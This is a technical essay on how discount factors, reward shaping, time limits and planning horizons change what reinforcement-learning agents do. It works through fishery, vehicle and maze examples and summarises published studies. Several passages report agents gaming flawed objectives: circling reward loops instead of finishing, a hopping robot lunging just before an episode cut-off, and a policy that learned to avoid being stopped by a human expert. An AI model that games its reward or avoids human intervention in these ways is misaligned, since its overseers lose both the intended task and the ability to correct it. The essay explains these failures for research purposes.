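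The vehicle's reward is wrong, since hardly anyone thinks a crash is only as bad as 20 steps of waiting, but the error does not affect behaviour when γ is below 0.95. An engineer could set the penalty while training with γ = 0.9, see that the vehicle always waits, and later raise γ to 0.99 for an unrelated reason. The vehicle would then crash, even though the reward had not changed. It will keep waiting only if the crash penalty exceeds the effective horizon, which is 100 at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999.

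The problem is milder if the obstacle eventually clears. If it clears after 30 steps, the switching point rises to a γ of about 0.97. If it clears in fewer than 20 steps, waiting is better at every γ.

### Adding a constant to every reward

In a task that never ends, only the differences between rewards affect how policies rank. Adding a constant c to every reward raises the return of every policy by the same amount, c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ), so their ranking stays the same.

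Adding a constant c to every reward adds c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ) to the discounted return of an episode that ends after T steps. At γ = 0.99 and c = 1, that is 9.6 for an episode of ten steps and 100 for one that never ends. The constant therefore favors longer episodes if it is positive and shorter ones if it is negative.

With 2 added to every reward, the blocked vehicle receives 1 for each step of waiting and −18 for a crash, so it waits rather than crashes at every γ. With 1 added to every reward on the six-position line, the robot receives 0 for each step it stays at the start, while walking to the goal still gives a total of −10. It therefore stays at every γ, even γ = 1, and raising the discount factor can no longer get it to the goal.

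This happens because the shift doesn't add the constant to the zero rewards that follow the end of an episode. The ranking would not change if the agent also received the constant for all those later steps, as a lump sum of c/(1 − γ) when the episode ends. It also doesn't change when every episode has the same length whatever the agent does, though time limits cause other problems, which the next section covers.

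### Loops that earn reward without finishing

When the rewards along the way are positive, a higher γ makes ending the episode less attractive. Suppose an agent can circle a loop that gives a reward of 0.5 per step, or take one step to a goal that gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. Circling forever has a discounted return of 0.5/(1 − γ), so the agent goes to the goal when γ is below 0.95 and circles when it is above. At γ = 1, the return from circling is infinite, so the agent circles no matter how large the finite reward at the goal is.

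Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call this the positive circuits problem. They came to it by studying agents that people train by pressing one key for reward and another for punishment. Researchers in that field had been using unusually low discount factors, often 0.75 or less and sometimes 0. One group did use 0.99, but with steps of 5 milliseconds, which cuts the weight of a reward one second away to 0.13. Nobody had remarked on the pattern, which Knox and Stone suspected was related to how generous people are. In two earlier data sets, 45 of 46 trainers had given more reward than punishment overall, including eight whose agents could not clear ten lines in a game of Tetris.

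Knox and Stone tested the idea in user studies and re-analyses published between 2012 and 2015. In each, a program learned to predict the trainer's reward for every action in every state, and the agent then maximised the discounted sum of those predictions.

Knox and Stone studied mountain car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. They took reward models from 19 past trainers, kept them fixed, and had an agent learn from each at 15 values of γ, cutting off any episode after 400 steps. The car never reached the top with any of the 19 models at γ = 1, or with 18 of them at γ = 0.99. Yet for every model, the agent collected more predicted human reward per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, so it was doing better on its own objective while doing worse on the task. Knox and Stone watched five of the γ = 1 agents, and all five were going round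 in circles.

But those 19 people had been training an agent with γ = 0, and they might have given different rewards to a more far-sighted one. So Knox and Stone also ran the experiment live. People recruited online trained a simulated robot to cross a maze of 30 squares, where the shortest route took 19 moves. Each person trained an agent with one of five discount factors, and the session stopped after five arrivals at the goal or 300 steps. The experiment produced usable data from 42 participants, with seven to ten in each group.

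Success fell steadily as γ rose. The share of agents that arrived all five times was significantly lower at γ = 1 than at γ = 0 (p = 0.0006), and also at 0.9 (p = 0.03), but not at 0.7. Of the 42 learned reward models, 35 contained a loop with a positive total reward. Most trainers with γ at 0.99 or above tried to adapt by giving more punishment than reward, but half of the trainers who gave mostly punishment still created a positive loop.

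Knox and Stone then changed only how the task ended. Reaching the goal now sent the robot back to the start, and the rewards it earned afterwards counted towards its return, so reaching the goal no longer cut off further reward. With 20 to 23 participants per group, success was now about the same at every γ below 1, and the rate of full success was highest at γ = 0.99.

A high γ also had an advantage when agents that had learned the route found it blocked by an obstacle. At γ = 0.99, 9 of 19 still found a way to the goal, compared with 1 of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at lower values. The far-sighted agents had apparently learned something about where the goal was, whereas the short-sighted ones had mostly learned a sequence of moves.

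Making every reward negative avoids positive loops, but if the task also has a bad ending, it recreates the problem of the blocked vehicle, because the agent can escape further penalties by reaching that ending. Knox and Stone added a pit to the maze, closer to the start than the goal, and note that a trainer who only punishes would probably teach the robot to jump into it. With γ = 0.99, the version of this maze that returned the agent to the start once again did much better than the version that ended (p < 0.0001 for reaching the goal ten times).

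In the version that ended, the weaker of two planners, which mostly updated its estimates for nearby squares, reached the goal ten times more often than the nearly optimal one (p = 0.04). Knox and Stone suspect that it was worse at finding the positive loops. That explanation is a guess, and the groups had only 14 and 16 people, but it fits the other results. If the objective favours the wrong behaviour, a poor optimiser can do less harm than a good one. In the maze without a pit, however, the weaker planner did far worse than the stronger one in the version that returned to the start.

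These are small, old experiments with simple tasks, and the authors say that other instructions or another way of giving reward might change the results. The mechanism doesn't depend on human trainers, though. Any reward function with a positive loop will produce it if γ is high enough.

### Shaping rewards and the discount factor they contain

Designers often create such loops when they add small rewards to guide the agent towards a distant goal, a practice called reward shaping. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for every step towards the goal and no penalty for steps away from it. It can then step forward and back forever, getting a reward of 1 every two steps.

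Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known bugs of this sort to the form of the added reward and found a form that is safe. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might be higher for states closer to the goal. For a move from s to s′, the added reward is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over two steps, the added rewards come to

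[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀).

The middle term cancels, and the same happens at every later step. After T steps, only γ^TΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. In an endless task with bounded potentials and γ below 1, the first term goes to zero as T grows. In a task that ends, it is zero if the designer sets Φ to 0 at every ending, including the bad ones. In both cases, the added reward changes every policy's return by −Φ(s₀), which doesn't depend on what the agent does, so the optimal policy stays the same. Ng and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the transitions and rewards, an added reward of any other form can make a suboptimal policy look optimal in some problem.

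The cancellation works only if the γ inside F is the same as the γ in the objective. If the shaping term contains a different value, γ′, it can be split into two parts:

γ′Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ′ − γ)Φ(s′).

The part in brackets cancels as before. The other part remains, so on every step the agent gets an extra reward that depends on where it is.

Suppose a robot is one step from a goal that gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. The robot can also stand still and earn nothing. Its current position has a potential of 100, the goal has a potential of 0, and the objective uses γ = 0.99. If the shaping term also uses 0.99, each step of standing still gives −1, for a discounted total of −100, and going to the goal gives 10 − 100 = −90. The goal is better by 10, as it was without shaping. But if the shaping term is just the difference in potential, which amounts to using a discount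 factor of γ′ = 1 in that term, standing still gives 0 and going to the goal still gives −90, so the robot stands beside the goal forever. With these numbers, any γ′ above 0.991 has the same effect.

If γ′ is lower than γ, the leftover term is negative wherever the potential is positive, so the agent receives a penalty for every step it spends in the states the designer meant to encourage. This mismatch is easy to introduce by accident. The shaping reward may be in the environment's code and γ in the learning algorithm's settings, so someone who tries several values of γ changes γ but not γ′.

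### When the stakeholder wants the total

In most of these examples, the stakeholder cares about the undiscounted total, but the agent maximises the discounted total. *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) argues that raising γ may not close this gap if the agent can return to states it has already visited.

Their example has two ordinary states and an ending. Moving from the first state to the second costs 1. From the second state, the agent can finish, which costs 1, or return to the first, which earns a reward of γ. It can also stay in the first state at a cost of 1 per step, but this is never better. Starting from the first state, finishing gives an undiscounted total of −2 and a discounted return of −1 − γ. Going back and forth forever loses 1 − γ per circuit before discounting, so its total is minus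 infinity, but its discounted return is exactly −1. The discounted objective therefore favors going back and forth for every γ between 0 and 1, even though that policy has the worst possible undiscounted total.

This is consistent with Blackwell's theorem, by which a finite problem has one policy that is optimal for all γ close enough to 1. The theorem applies to a single problem, and here the reward for going back changes with γ, so each γ comes with a slightly different problem. If that reward is fixed at 0.9, finishing becomes better once γ² + γ is greater than 1.9, at γ above about 0.966. A fixed reward nearer to 1 moves this switching point towards 1, as a longer delay does in the five-step loops.

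Yin and colleagues also derive an upper bound on how much of the total an agent can lose by learning from discounted returns. Two of its three terms vanish as the agent's value estimates become exact. The third is proportional to L(1 − γ), where L is the length of the longest possible episode, and better learning doesn't reduce it. If the agent can go round a loop forever, L is infinite and so is the bound, whatever the value of γ. The agent may still lose nothing in that case, but the bound can't rule out a loss.

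They propose two remedies. One is to change the value the agent assigns to the ending, normally zero. In their example, an ending worth 2/γ raises the discounted return of finishing from −1 − γ to −1 + γ, which beats −1. In the simplest case, a deterministic task with the same reward r on every step, the agent would get r/(1 − γ) by continuing forever. The discounted and total returns rank policies in the same order if the ending's value is above this amount when r is negative, or below it when r is positive. On the other side, the order reverses.

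Experiments tested this on two standard control problems with γ = 0.99. In CartPole, the agent earns 1 for each step that it keeps a pole balanced, so r/(1 − γ) is 100. When the ending was worth 0, agents learned to balance the pole for the full 500 steps. When it was worth 100.1, one of the two algorithms learned to drop the pole within ten steps, while the other kept it up for more than 100 steps but still did worse than with an ending worth 0. In Acrobot, the agent loses 1 per step until it swings a jointed arm up to a target height. With an ending worth −100.1, neither algorithm ever finished.

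A third test, similar to the six-position line, uses a random ten-state problem. Ordinary steps carry a penalty between 0.1 and 0.2, and the step that ends the episode carries a penalty of 20. At γ = 0.99, the discounted penalties for continuing forever total only 10 to 20, so the agents never finished when the ending had a value of 0. When the ending had a large positive value, calculated from the paper's theorem, episodes lasted about 100 steps.

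This remedy assumes that the stakeholder wants to maximize the undiscounted total reward. For the blocked vehicle, waiting forever incurs an infinite total penalty and crashing incurs a total penalty of 20, so an agent that maximized the total would crash. The reward has to change in this case, because bringing the discounted return closer to the total would only make crashing optimal at more values of γ.

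The other remedy is for larger problems, where nobody can calculate the right value for the ending. The algorithm records complete episodes and ranks them by total return. It then assigns them new discounted returns so that a higher total always goes with a higher discounted return, with a minimum slope between the two among the better episodes. It adds the same amount to every reward in an episode to produce that episode's new discounted return. This can change a reward's sign and can give the same action in the same state different rewards in different episodes.

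In simulated landing and walking tasks, switching to this method halfway through training improved results in every test at γ = 0.97. In the two landing tasks, results rose to about the level of ordinary training at 0.99. With walking episodes of up to 8,000 steps, agents that used the method at γ = 0.99 ended with better results than ordinary training at both 0.99 and 0.999. At 0.999, discounted returns often went above 1,000, and Yin and colleagues think the neural networks had trouble fitting numbers that large. The method adds a setting, the minimum slope, and its results can be sensitive to that setting. In one landing task, raising the slope from 0.1 to 0.4 cut one algorithm's average score from 218 to 119, with wide variation between runs.

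## How finite horizons and time limits change behaviour

The endings in the previous section were events in the task, such as crashing or reaching the goal. Rewards can also stop counting toward the objective at a fixed step while the environment keeps running, and this changes what is optimal even when γ = 1.

### A stock that grows back

Suppose an agent manages a fishery with a stock of 100 units and gets a reward of 1 for each unit it catches. On each step it can take 20, and the remaining 80 will grow back to 100 before the next step, or it can take all 100, and nothing will ever grow back.

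With no end date, taking 20 on every step has a discounted return of 20/(1 − γ), and taking everything has a return of 100. The two are equal at γ = 0.8. Above that the agent preserves the stock forever, and below it the agent liquidates the stock on the first step. Waiting a few steps before liquidating is never the best plan. After k harvests, the return is

20/(1 − γ) + γ^k · [100 − 20/(1 − γ)],

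and if the bracket is positive, k should be zero, while if it is negative, k should be as large as possible.

The original economic version of this problem is in Clark's *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species* (1973), which compares the growth rate of a harvested species with the return its owner could get on other assets. If the species grows more slowly, the owner can make more money by harvesting it to extinction and investing the proceeds. Blue whales were an example. The fishery follows the same rule. A discount factor of 0.8 corresponds to an interest rate of 0.2/0.8, or 25% per step, which is also the rate at which 80 units grow to 100.

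Clark's work adds the condition that the last animals must still sell for more than they cost to catch, which the example meets by construction. In *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser (1979) model a net benefit that is not simply proportional to the catch. They found that extinction is then optimal when the interest rate exceeds the species' growth potential, but only if the stock starts small.

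### Working backwards from the last step

If the fishery instead has an end date and no discounting, the standard solution method is backward induction. It finds the best action for the last step, uses the value of that action to find the best action for the step before, and continues back to the start.

| Steps left | Take 20, then act optimally | Take all 100 | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 100 | take all |
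| 2 | 20 + 100 = 120 | 100 | take 20 |
| 3 | 20 + 120 = 140 | 100 | take 20 |
| 10 | 20 + 260 = 280 | 100 | take 20 |

With T steps, the agent therefore takes 20 on every step but the last, when it takes everything, for a total of 20T + 80. The stock is the same size on every step, so the best action depends on the number of steps left as well as on the state. Tessler and Mannor (2020) note in *Reward Tweaking* that the usual remedy is to add the remaining horizon to the state. A full stock with one step left and a full stock with nine steps left then count as different states, so an ordinary policy can choose a different action in each.

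When the objective has an end date, the agent liquidates the stock under any discount factor up to and including 1, and discounting only affects when. With two or more steps left, taking 20 now is better than liquidating for 100 if 20 + 100γ exceeds 100, so the switching point is still 0.8. An agent with a lower γ liquidates at once, and an agent with a higher γ waits until the last step.

A longer horizon only delays the liquidation. With T = 1,000, the agent manages the fishery perfectly for 999 steps, and an engineer who watched the first 500 would have no reason to suspect a problem. The liquidation brings in 80 more than a normal harvest. If the owner meant to keep fishing, four more steps of lost harvests cancel that gain, and the owner is worse off from the fifth onwards.

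Optimal plans in many richer problems have the same shape. *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control* (Faulwasser and Grüne, 2020) gives the example of a fishery in continuous time, where the stock's growth depends on its density and the fishing rate can take any value from 0 to 5. The best steady density is 2.75, with a fishing rate of 2.25. Optimal plans that start from densities of 0.5, 2.5 and 4.5 all move to 2.75 as fast as possible, stay there, and then fish at the maximum rate in the final stretch, because the objective gives no value to fish left at the end. This is the turnpike property, named after a motorway that is worth joining for any long journey, wherever it starts and finishes. Formally, an optimal plan can spend only a limited time more than a given distance from the steady state, and that limit doesn't depend on the horizon.

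### Putting a value on what is left

The direct fix is to add a terminal value to the return, based on the state in which the plan ends. At γ = 0.9, taking 20 per step forever from a full stock is worth 20/(1 − 0.9) = 200. Suppose the terminal value is 200 for a full stock and zero for an empty one. With one step left, taking 20 is then worth 20 + 0.9 × 200 = 200, while taking everything is worth 100, so the agent preserves the stock. A full stock is therefore still worth 200 with one step left, and the same calculation applies with any number of steps left. With the right terminal value, even a one-step plan produces the same policy as an infinite horizon.

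*Adaptive Horizon Model Predictive Control and Al'brekht's Method* (2019) describes the value function of the infinite-horizon problem as the ideal terminal cost, if it can be computed. The paper also gives a practical reason to use a terminal cost, which is that it usually allows a shorter planning horizon.

The terminal value need not be exact. In the fishery at γ = 0.9, the agent preserves the stock if the terminal value is above 80/0.9, or about 89, so a designer could enter half the true value of 200 without changing the outcome. But a designer who valued the remaining fish at their sale price straight after the harvest would enter 80. Taking 20 would then be worth 92, less than the 100 from taking everything, so the agent would liquidate the stock on the last step. A terminal value that is the same for every state, however large, has no effect on the choice.

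A terminal value that is too high causes the opposite mistake. Suppose the owner's discount factor is really 0.7, so liquidating at once is right, but somebody has left the terminal value at 200.

| Steps left | Take 20 on every step, then receive 200 | Take all 100 | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 100 | take 20 |
| 2 | 132 | 100 | take 20 |
| 3 | 112.4 | 100 | take 20 |
| 4 | 98.7 | 100 | take all |

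Each step of the plan multiplies the error in the terminal value by γ, and four steps are enough here to make the error too small to matter at the start. A poor terminal value therefore does less harm in a long plan than in a short one, but when γ is near 1 the plan may have to be very long.

### Planning again at every step

Many controllers with no fixed end time plan N steps ahead, carry out the first action, observe the result and plan again over the next N steps. Engineers call this model predictive control or receding-horizon control.

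In the fishery with no discounting, every plan of two or more steps ends with a liquidation, but the first action is always to take 20. Since the controller never gets past the first action, the liquidation stays N − 1 steps away forever. Planning again removes the end effect without any terminal value. (With N = 1, the first action is also the last, and the stock is gone.)

Melhani, Grüne and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Control of Pandemic Dynamics via Model Predictive Control*, found the same pattern in a simulated epidemic based on Italy in January 2021. Their controller sets the level of social contact and the rate of vaccination each day, weighing economic losses against deaths and overfull hospitals. A single plan of 30 to 120 days holds a strict lockdown, then reopens the economy too early as its last day approaches, because consequences after that day don't count. When the controller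 replanned every day, it held the lockdown for about 45 days and then reopened gradually. Over 149 days, the realised value of its objective differed by less than 0.15% between planning windows of 7 and 70 days. The test was easy, though, because the hospitals began so close to their limit that even a seven-day plan covered the danger, and because the simulated epidemic followed the same model the controller used to plan.

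If the best long-run behaviour is to stay in one steady state, the long-run average cost approaches the best possible as the planning window grows. This holds for a fairly broad class of problems, under technical conditions on how costs and controls behave around that state.

Postponement is harmful when the agent never takes an action its owner wants. Suppose the fishery is empty and the agent can restock it for 150, after which the usual choices return on the next step. Restocking is worthwhile in the long run because steady harvests of 20 recover the cost within eight steps. A plan of N steps that restocks at once and liquidates at the end has a total of −150 + 20(N − 2) + 100, which is −10 for N = 4 and +10 for N = 5. With a four-step window, the agent calculates on every step that restocking would lose 10, so the fishery stays empty forever. With a five-step window, it restocks because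 its plan includes a liquidation that it will never carry out.

A longer window solves the problem in that case. In *Linearly discounted economic MPC without terminal conditions for periodic optimal operation*, Schwenkel, Hadorn and colleagues (2022) analyse an example where no window is long enough to be safe. The system has three states, −1, 0 and 1, and the controller minimises cost. At −1 it can wait or move to 0, and either costs 1. Moving from 0 to 1 is free, and moving from 1 back to 0 costs 1.5. The best policy is to leave −1 and alternate between 0 and 1, which costs an average of 0.75 per step, whereas waiting costs 1 per step.

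With a window of three steps, the two candidate plans are

move at once: 1 + 0 + 1.5 = 2.5

wait one step, then move: 1 + 1 + 0 = 2.

Waiting incurs a smaller total penalty because the plan then ends just before the heavily penalised move. The controller waits, is then at −1 with a new three-step window, and waits again. Waiting has the same half-unit advantage at every odd horizon of three or more steps, so the controller never leaves at those horizons, while at every even horizon it leaves immediately.

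A terminal value corrects this. Ending at 1 leaves the controller 0.75 worse off than ending at 0, and adding that amount makes the totals 2.5 for moving at once and 2.75 for waiting, so moving at once has the lower total. But the correction requires knowing the best cycle in advance. Schwenkel and colleagues instead multiply the cost at step k by (N − k)/N, so the weights fall linearly over the window. For N = 3 the weights are 1, 2/3 and 1/3, and the totals become 1.5 for moving and 1.67 for waiting. This works for every window length in the example, and they prove that for a wide class of systems, a long enough window brings the long-run average cost as close to the optimum as desired. Ordinary exponential discounting doesn't give this guarantee, because no fixed γ below 1 is high enough for every problem. The linear weights can need very long windows in practice. *On discount functions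 for economic model predictive control without terminal conditions* (Schwenkel, Briem and colleagues, 2024) extended the guarantee to many other weightings, some of which gave much better results with short windows.

A controller's training objective can lead it to habitually postpone reaching its goal. In *LePlanner*, Bansal, Naphade and colleagues (2026) trained a network to plan five blocks of actions for pushing a T-shaped object to a target. The objective mainly rewarded being at the target after the fifth block. The controller succeeded in 88% of 50 test episodes when it carried out whole plans, but in 52% when it planned again after every block, even though replanning should help.

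Each plan reached the target at block five, even when the target was only one block away, and each new plan reset the deadline. Bansal and colleagues call this "horizon-reset procrastination". They fitted a simple rule in which each new plan changes the remaining distance D to 0.579D + 0.041. Under that rule the distance settles at about 0.097 and never reaches zero, which fits their finding that four times as many steps brought no improvement. When they changed the objective to reward arriving at the time the target was reached in the training data, success with constant replanning rose 42 points to 94%, while success with whole plans stayed at 88%. These results come from one preprint with 50 episodes per condition, which is too few to settle small differences. Bansal and colleagues discount gaps below about eight points, but the rise with constant replanning is far larger.

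### When the time limit belongs only to the training

Reinforcement-learning agents usually train in episodes with a maximum length, after which the environment resets. Sometimes the limit is part of the task, as in a timed game, but often it is there only to give the agent varied experience. Termination means the task itself has ended, and truncation means the training set-up has cut the episode short.

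Termination and truncation need different handling because most algorithms learn values by bootstrapping, which means using their own current estimates as part of the learning target. After an action with reward r that leads to state s′, the algorithm moves its estimate towards r + γV(s′), where V(s′) is its current estimate of the value of s′. No reward can follow a termination, so the target there is just r. If the code also uses r as the target at a truncation, the agent learns that no reward can follow the cut-off.

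Take the fishery with γ = 0.9 and no end date, but with training episodes of 8 steps. If the agent can see the clock and the code treats the cut-off as a termination, it learns the result of backward induction and liquidates on step 8. If it can't see the clock, it has to give a full stock a single value, although the targets differ between the last step and the others. An agent that takes 20 every time has a full stock on all 8 steps, and on one of them the target leaves out the future. On average,

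V = 20 + 0.9 × (7/8) × V, so V = 94,

when the true value is 200. The hidden cut-off acts like a one-in-eight chance of breakdown and lowers the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.79, just below the switching point. Since 94 is less than 100, the agent changes to taking everything on the first step. But then it no longer reaches the cut-off with a full stock. If it occasionally tries taking 20 on the first step, the target is 20 + 0.9 × 100 = 110, and taking 20 looks better again. The agent can swing between the two policies without settling, although nothing in the fishery has changed. With bootstrapping at the cut-off, the equation is V = 20 + 0.9V and the value is 200, whatever the episode length.

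Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) set out both remedies in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*. If the limit is part of the task, the agent should receive the remaining time as an input. If the limit exists only in training, the algorithm should bootstrap from the last state, in effect using the agent's own estimate of that state's value as a terminal value.

The simplest problem in "Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning" has two states. In the first, the agent can stay for no reward or jump for a reward of 1. Jumping leads to a trap with a penalty of 1 on every later step. The best plan is to jump on the last step, but an agent that can't observe the time remaining can't learn this, so the best it can do is stay. In a small grid with goal rewards of 50 and 20, a penalty of 1 per move and episodes of three steps, three versions of the same algorithm learned different policies. The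 standard agent always went for the nearest goal, even when it had too little time to get there. The agent that could observe the time remaining stood still in those cases. The agent that bootstrapped at the time limit went for the more valuable goal, which is optimal without a time limit.

Pardo and colleagues also tested 19 simulated control tasks with PPO, a widely used deep-learning algorithm. Adding the remaining time to the agent's input improved performance and stability on several of them, most of all at γ = 1, where standard PPO often broke down. With a 300-step limit, a one-legged hopping robot that could observe the remaining time learned to throw itself forward just before the episode ended, because the extra distance counted and the fall that followed did not. This was optimal for the objective but would be useless if the robot had to keep going. When the researchers instead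 bootstrapped at the cut-off, a robot trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

Pardo and colleagues also tested the effect of the replay buffer, a store of past experience that many algorithms learn from repeatedly. Earlier work had found that large buffers badly slowed learning in a grid task with a 200-step limit. They reproduced this over 30 runs, but when they added bootstrapping at the cut-off, buffer size made almost no difference. Without bootstrapping, large buffers had slowed learning because old records of where the cut-offs fell became misleading as the agent's behaviour changed.

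Agents that aren't told how much time remains often still do reasonably well, for instance if the limit is so long that episodes seldom reach it, if they can infer the time from their observations, or if the discount factor γ is low enough that rewards after the limit matter little.

### Current practice

Researchers now widely accept the distinction, and *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls bootstrapping at time limits but not at true endings standard practice. *rl-triton* (2026), a library of fast routines for this part of training, takes separate markers for termination and truncation. It uses a value of zero for what follows a termination and a value the caller supplies for what follows a truncation. The caller has to supply this value because the next stored entry belongs to a new episode, and using it would credit the agent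 with a state it never reached.

The error is still easy to make. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) ranks this distinction as the most consequential implementation detail in the field. A similar mistake can occur when evaluating a finished policy. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) describes how counting every timed-out robot episode as a failure underestimates policies that would have succeeded with more time. It reduces this bias by bootstrapping from learned values.

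Bootstrapping relies on those values being roughly right, which they aren't early in training. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) instead lets episodes run past the nominal limit until the rewards left out are too small to matter. By the earlier bound on late rewards, an 8-step fishery episode at γ = 0.9 would need 66 extra steps to bring their discounted total below 1.

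It isn't always obvious whether to record an event as a termination or a truncation. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), a human expert can stop a robot that is about to go wrong, and the robot learns from the stops. When the stops were recorded as terminations, the policy learned to avoid them above all else, even with the added reward set to zero everywhere, because being stopped meant losing all later reward. Its success at the task collapsed. The paper therefore records stops as truncations, so that any penalty for being stopped has to come from the reward, where a designer can see it and set its size.

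*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* uses the same effect on purpose. When the agent breaks a constraint, the episode continues, but the objective multiplies the weight of all later rewards by e^(−λc), where c is the size of the violation and λ sets how steeply the weight falls as c grows. This deters violations only while the later rewards are positive. If they were negative, as for the vehicle stuck behind an obstacle, the agent would have a reason to break the constraint, because doing so would reduce the penalties still to come.

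## Why the discount factor used in training differs from the one intended

Even when an engineer knows exactly how a stakeholder weights later rewards, training with a lower discount factor than the intended one may produce better behaviour by the stakeholder's own measure. When data is scarce, long-range plans rely on estimates that are mostly noise. Learning algorithms also become slower and less stable as the discount factor γ approaches 1.

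### Planning with a model estimated from little data

Suppose the delivery robot's depot now offers two parcels. Parcel A gives a reward of 1 and parcel B gives 0.9. After delivering either parcel, the robot is equally likely to end up on a busy street, where it earns an extra 1 on the way back, or on a quiet street, where it earns nothing extra. A is therefore better by 0.1 at every γ.

The engineers don't know these probabilities, so they estimate them from ten trips with each parcel. Say that A led to the busy street four times and B six times. In the estimated model, B's advantage is

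−0.1 + γ(0.6 − 0.4) = 0.2γ − 0.1,

and a planner with γ above ½ picks B. Over all the samples that ten trips per parcel could produce, the planner wrongly picks B 25% of the time at γ = 0.99, 13% at 0.4, 6% at 0.3 and never at 0. With 100 trips per parcel, the error rate at 0.99 falls to about 7%. A low γ can still respond to a large delayed effect. If B always led to the busy street and A never did, a planner with γ = 0.3 would rightly choose B.

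In 2015, Jiang, Kulesza, Singh and Lewis stated this in general form in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. They plan in an estimated model with a discount factor γ no higher than the intended one, γ_eval. The planning loss is the difference in value between the optimal policy and the resulting policy, both evaluated in the real environment using γ_eval.

Their upper bound on this loss has two terms. Let H and H_eval be the effective horizons for γ and γ_eval, let rewards lie between 0 and R, and let n be the number of observations of each action in each state. The bound is then

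R(H_eval − H) + 2RH²√(L/2n).

The first term is the value lost by planning less far ahead. The second comes from errors in the model. It contains H twice because a value can be as large as RH, which scales up any error in the transition probabilities, and because the error recurs at every step of the plan. L is a logarithm that grows with the number of policies that could be optimal at that γ for some set of transition probabilities. At γ = 0 there is only one such policy (apart from ties) because the transitions don't matter, so the planner can't fit noise in them.

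With L held fixed, the bound is smallest at H = √(2n/L)/4, so a hundred times as much data justifies a horizon about ten times as long, up to the intended one. But the bound is too loose to use for choosing γ. When γ_eval is 0.99 and R is 1, no policy's loss can exceed 100. For γ = 0.9, the bound's first term alone is 90, even in a problem where both discount factors give the same policy and the true loss is zero.

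Jiang and colleagues also ran experiments on random problems with ten states and two actions. According to *The Unintended Consequences of Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2023), policies planned with a shorter horizon often did better in the true environment than policies planned with the true discount factor, especially when there was less data. *POMRL* (2022) also found that the best γ rises with the amount of data. The best γ also rose when the planner gave more weight to a prior that contained the true transition probabilities, so it depends on how accurate the model is, whether that accuracy comes from data or from the prior.

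The trade-off also appears when a fixed number of planning steps replaces the discount factor. *HaM-World* (2026) kept a trained model unchanged and varied only how many steps ahead the controller planned. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. At 20 steps, scores on three of the four tasks were 9% to 86% lower than at the standard 6 steps, even though the controller replanned from a real observation at every step.

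### Missing information and uncontrollable inputs

Poor sensors can also favour a shorter horizon. In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand (2025) split the planning loss into a bias, the loss from a short horizon when the model is perfect, and a variance, the further loss from errors in the model. Their bound on the bias depends on how much values differ between states and how much actions change the chances of reaching each state. If actions don't affect the next state, the bias is zero and an agent with γ = 0 does as well as any other.

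An agent that can't tell two states apart has to treat them as an average of the two, and averages usually differ less than the things averaged, so ignoring the future tends to lose the agent less reward. Lefebvre and Durand generated 10,000 random problems with ten states and merged the states until the agent could distinguish only eight, six, four, two or one. The Blackwell threshold tended to fall as they merged more states, and with a single observation γ = 0 was enough to find the best policy. They searched for the threshold by lowering γ from 1 in steps of 0.01 until the optimal policy changed, so they could have missed thresholds above 0.99 and any case where the policy changed and changed back between two steps. They also compared against the best policy for the merged problem, so the shorter horizon doesn't recover the reward the agent loses by distinguishing fewer states.

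They then trained ten agents on CartPole, the pole-balancing task, for each combination of five discount factors from 0 to 0.98 and three levels of sensor noise. Without noise, the highest γ gave the best results. With moderate noise, a lower γ could do better, and with heavy noise no γ worked.

Some things an agent can't predict are also beyond its control, such as the number of patients who arrive at a hospital during a pandemic. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *Optimal discounting for offline Input-Driven MDP*, study problems in which the engineers know how the agent's actions work but have a poor model of these outside inputs. They bound the variance by γ/(1 − γ) times the error in the input probabilities times a measure of how much the inputs matter. The factor γ/(1 − γ) is 0 at γ = 0, 9 at γ = 0.9 and 99 at γ = 0.99.

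In Lefebvre and Durand's version of CartPole, the cart receives a reward of 0.5 per step in a safe central zone, 1.25 in a high-reward zone to one side, and −0.25 elsewhere. In the planner's model, the high-reward zone never moves. This is true in some episodes, but in others the zone changes sides on nine steps out of ten. They trained ten agents at each of five discount factors between 0.92 and 0.99. When the zone stayed still, longer horizons helped because the agent could give up immediate reward to reach it. When the zone moved, planning far ahead sometimes failed catastrophically.

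No single γ suits both kinds of episode, so Lefebvre and Durand look for a separate γ for each input. They prove that similar inputs have similar best discount factors, but only by assuming that the planning loss is a strongly convex (bowl-shaped) function of γ. This can't be exactly true for one estimated model of a finite problem, because γ affects the loss only through the policy. The loss stays constant until a change in γ changes the policy, and then it can jump. The theorem is best treated as a rule of thumb, though the loss averaged over many estimated models may be closer to bowl-shaped.

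### A lower discount factor acts as a prior

Engineers who lower γ because they have little data usually think of this as ignoring distant effects. Rathnam and colleagues show that it is also equivalent to mixing a particular assumption into the transition probabilities, and that this assumption is often poor.

Take a model in which the agent's move works normally with probability 1 − ε. With probability ε, the agent instead jumps to a state drawn from a fixed distribution, which is the same wherever the agent was and whatever it did. If T(s′) is the normal chance of reaching state s′ and c is the average value after a jump, the value of an action is

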